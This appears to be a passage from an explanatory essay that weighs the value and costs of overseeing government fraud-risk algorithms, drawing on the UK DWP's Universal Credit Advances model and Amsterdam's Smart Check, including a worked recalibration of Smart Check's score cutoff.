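Green's objection that human oversight makes flawed tools look legitimate applies to outside reviews too. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into whether the DWP's model discriminated by nationality and closed its inquiry in August 2026 with no further action. The IMA says in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it was assured, partly by classified information, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. But a model can treat nationalities differently without using nationality as an input, as Smart Check's first version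 did, and the DWP's own figures show that its model refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often. The classified evidence may have explained that gap, but the public cannot check it and has to rely on the IMA's account.

The DWP's case also supports the usual reply that oversight exposes weak systems if the results are public. The Public Accounts Committee criticised the department for not understanding the effects of its machine learning, and the DWP then agreed to publish its analysis of bias, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. Without that published analysis, nobody outside the department could have questioned how it judges couples. After a hearing in December 2025, the department's top official also told the committee how little money the model had directly saved.

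This works only while figures continue to be published. The transparency record omits 17 fields on the grounds that fraudsters could use them, and Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project notes that such omissions can't be appealed, unlike refusals under freedom of information law. In October 2026, a member of parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals proved correct, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The DWP's answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. The department said it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That may be literally true, since the Advances model refers requests to staff for review, but answers like this reduce trust in a department even when its system is sound.

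A statement that somebody has checked a system deserves little weight by itself, and less than a table of error rates, which critics can examine for mistakes.

### What checking and stopping cost

Oversight takes money from the programmes it protects. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, put the Advances model's direct savings at less than £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. That is at most £1.7 million a year, which would pay for about 33 staff at £50,000 each, including those who review the referrals. The DWP has not said what the model costs. Schofield argues that the department's controls as a whole have prevented far more fraud, which is plausible, but the model's share of that is unknown. Thorough monitoring could use up much of such a small saving, which is a good reason to reconsider the tool but not to leave it unchecked.

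Checks also delay people who have done nothing wrong. Half of the claimants the model referred for review and staff then approved waited at least a day for their advance, whereas the typical request that no control selected was paid the same day. A day can matter to someone who needs the advance to pay a bill. The random sample of low-risk requests puts some other honest claimants through a review.

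Stopping a system has drawbacks too. The Netherlands Court of Audit reports that after the Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets, civil servants had more work to do by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Some faulty systems are worth repairing. Epic's revised sepsis model, for example, outperformed the old one on the same patients.

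Smart Check had at least one fault of the repairable kind. More than half of the applications in its training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%. If the true share in live use was 7%, and nothing else had changed, a score of 0.56 would have meant a real risk of about 9%:

$$\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{0.07}{0.93}\approx 0.096, \qquad \frac{0.096}{1+0.096}\approx 0.09$$

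The city would have had to raise the cutoff to about 0.94 to select applications with a real risk of 56%. Lighthouse Reports agrees that a higher cutoff could easily have fixed the excess of flags. But it might not have removed the new bias, whose cause nobody has established. A second round of corrections could also have shifted the bias again. The city had already spent what the Pulitzer Center calls a vast amount of time and money. Amsterdam would have had a stronger reason to try again if Smart Check had been clearly better than the caseworkers at finding problem applications.
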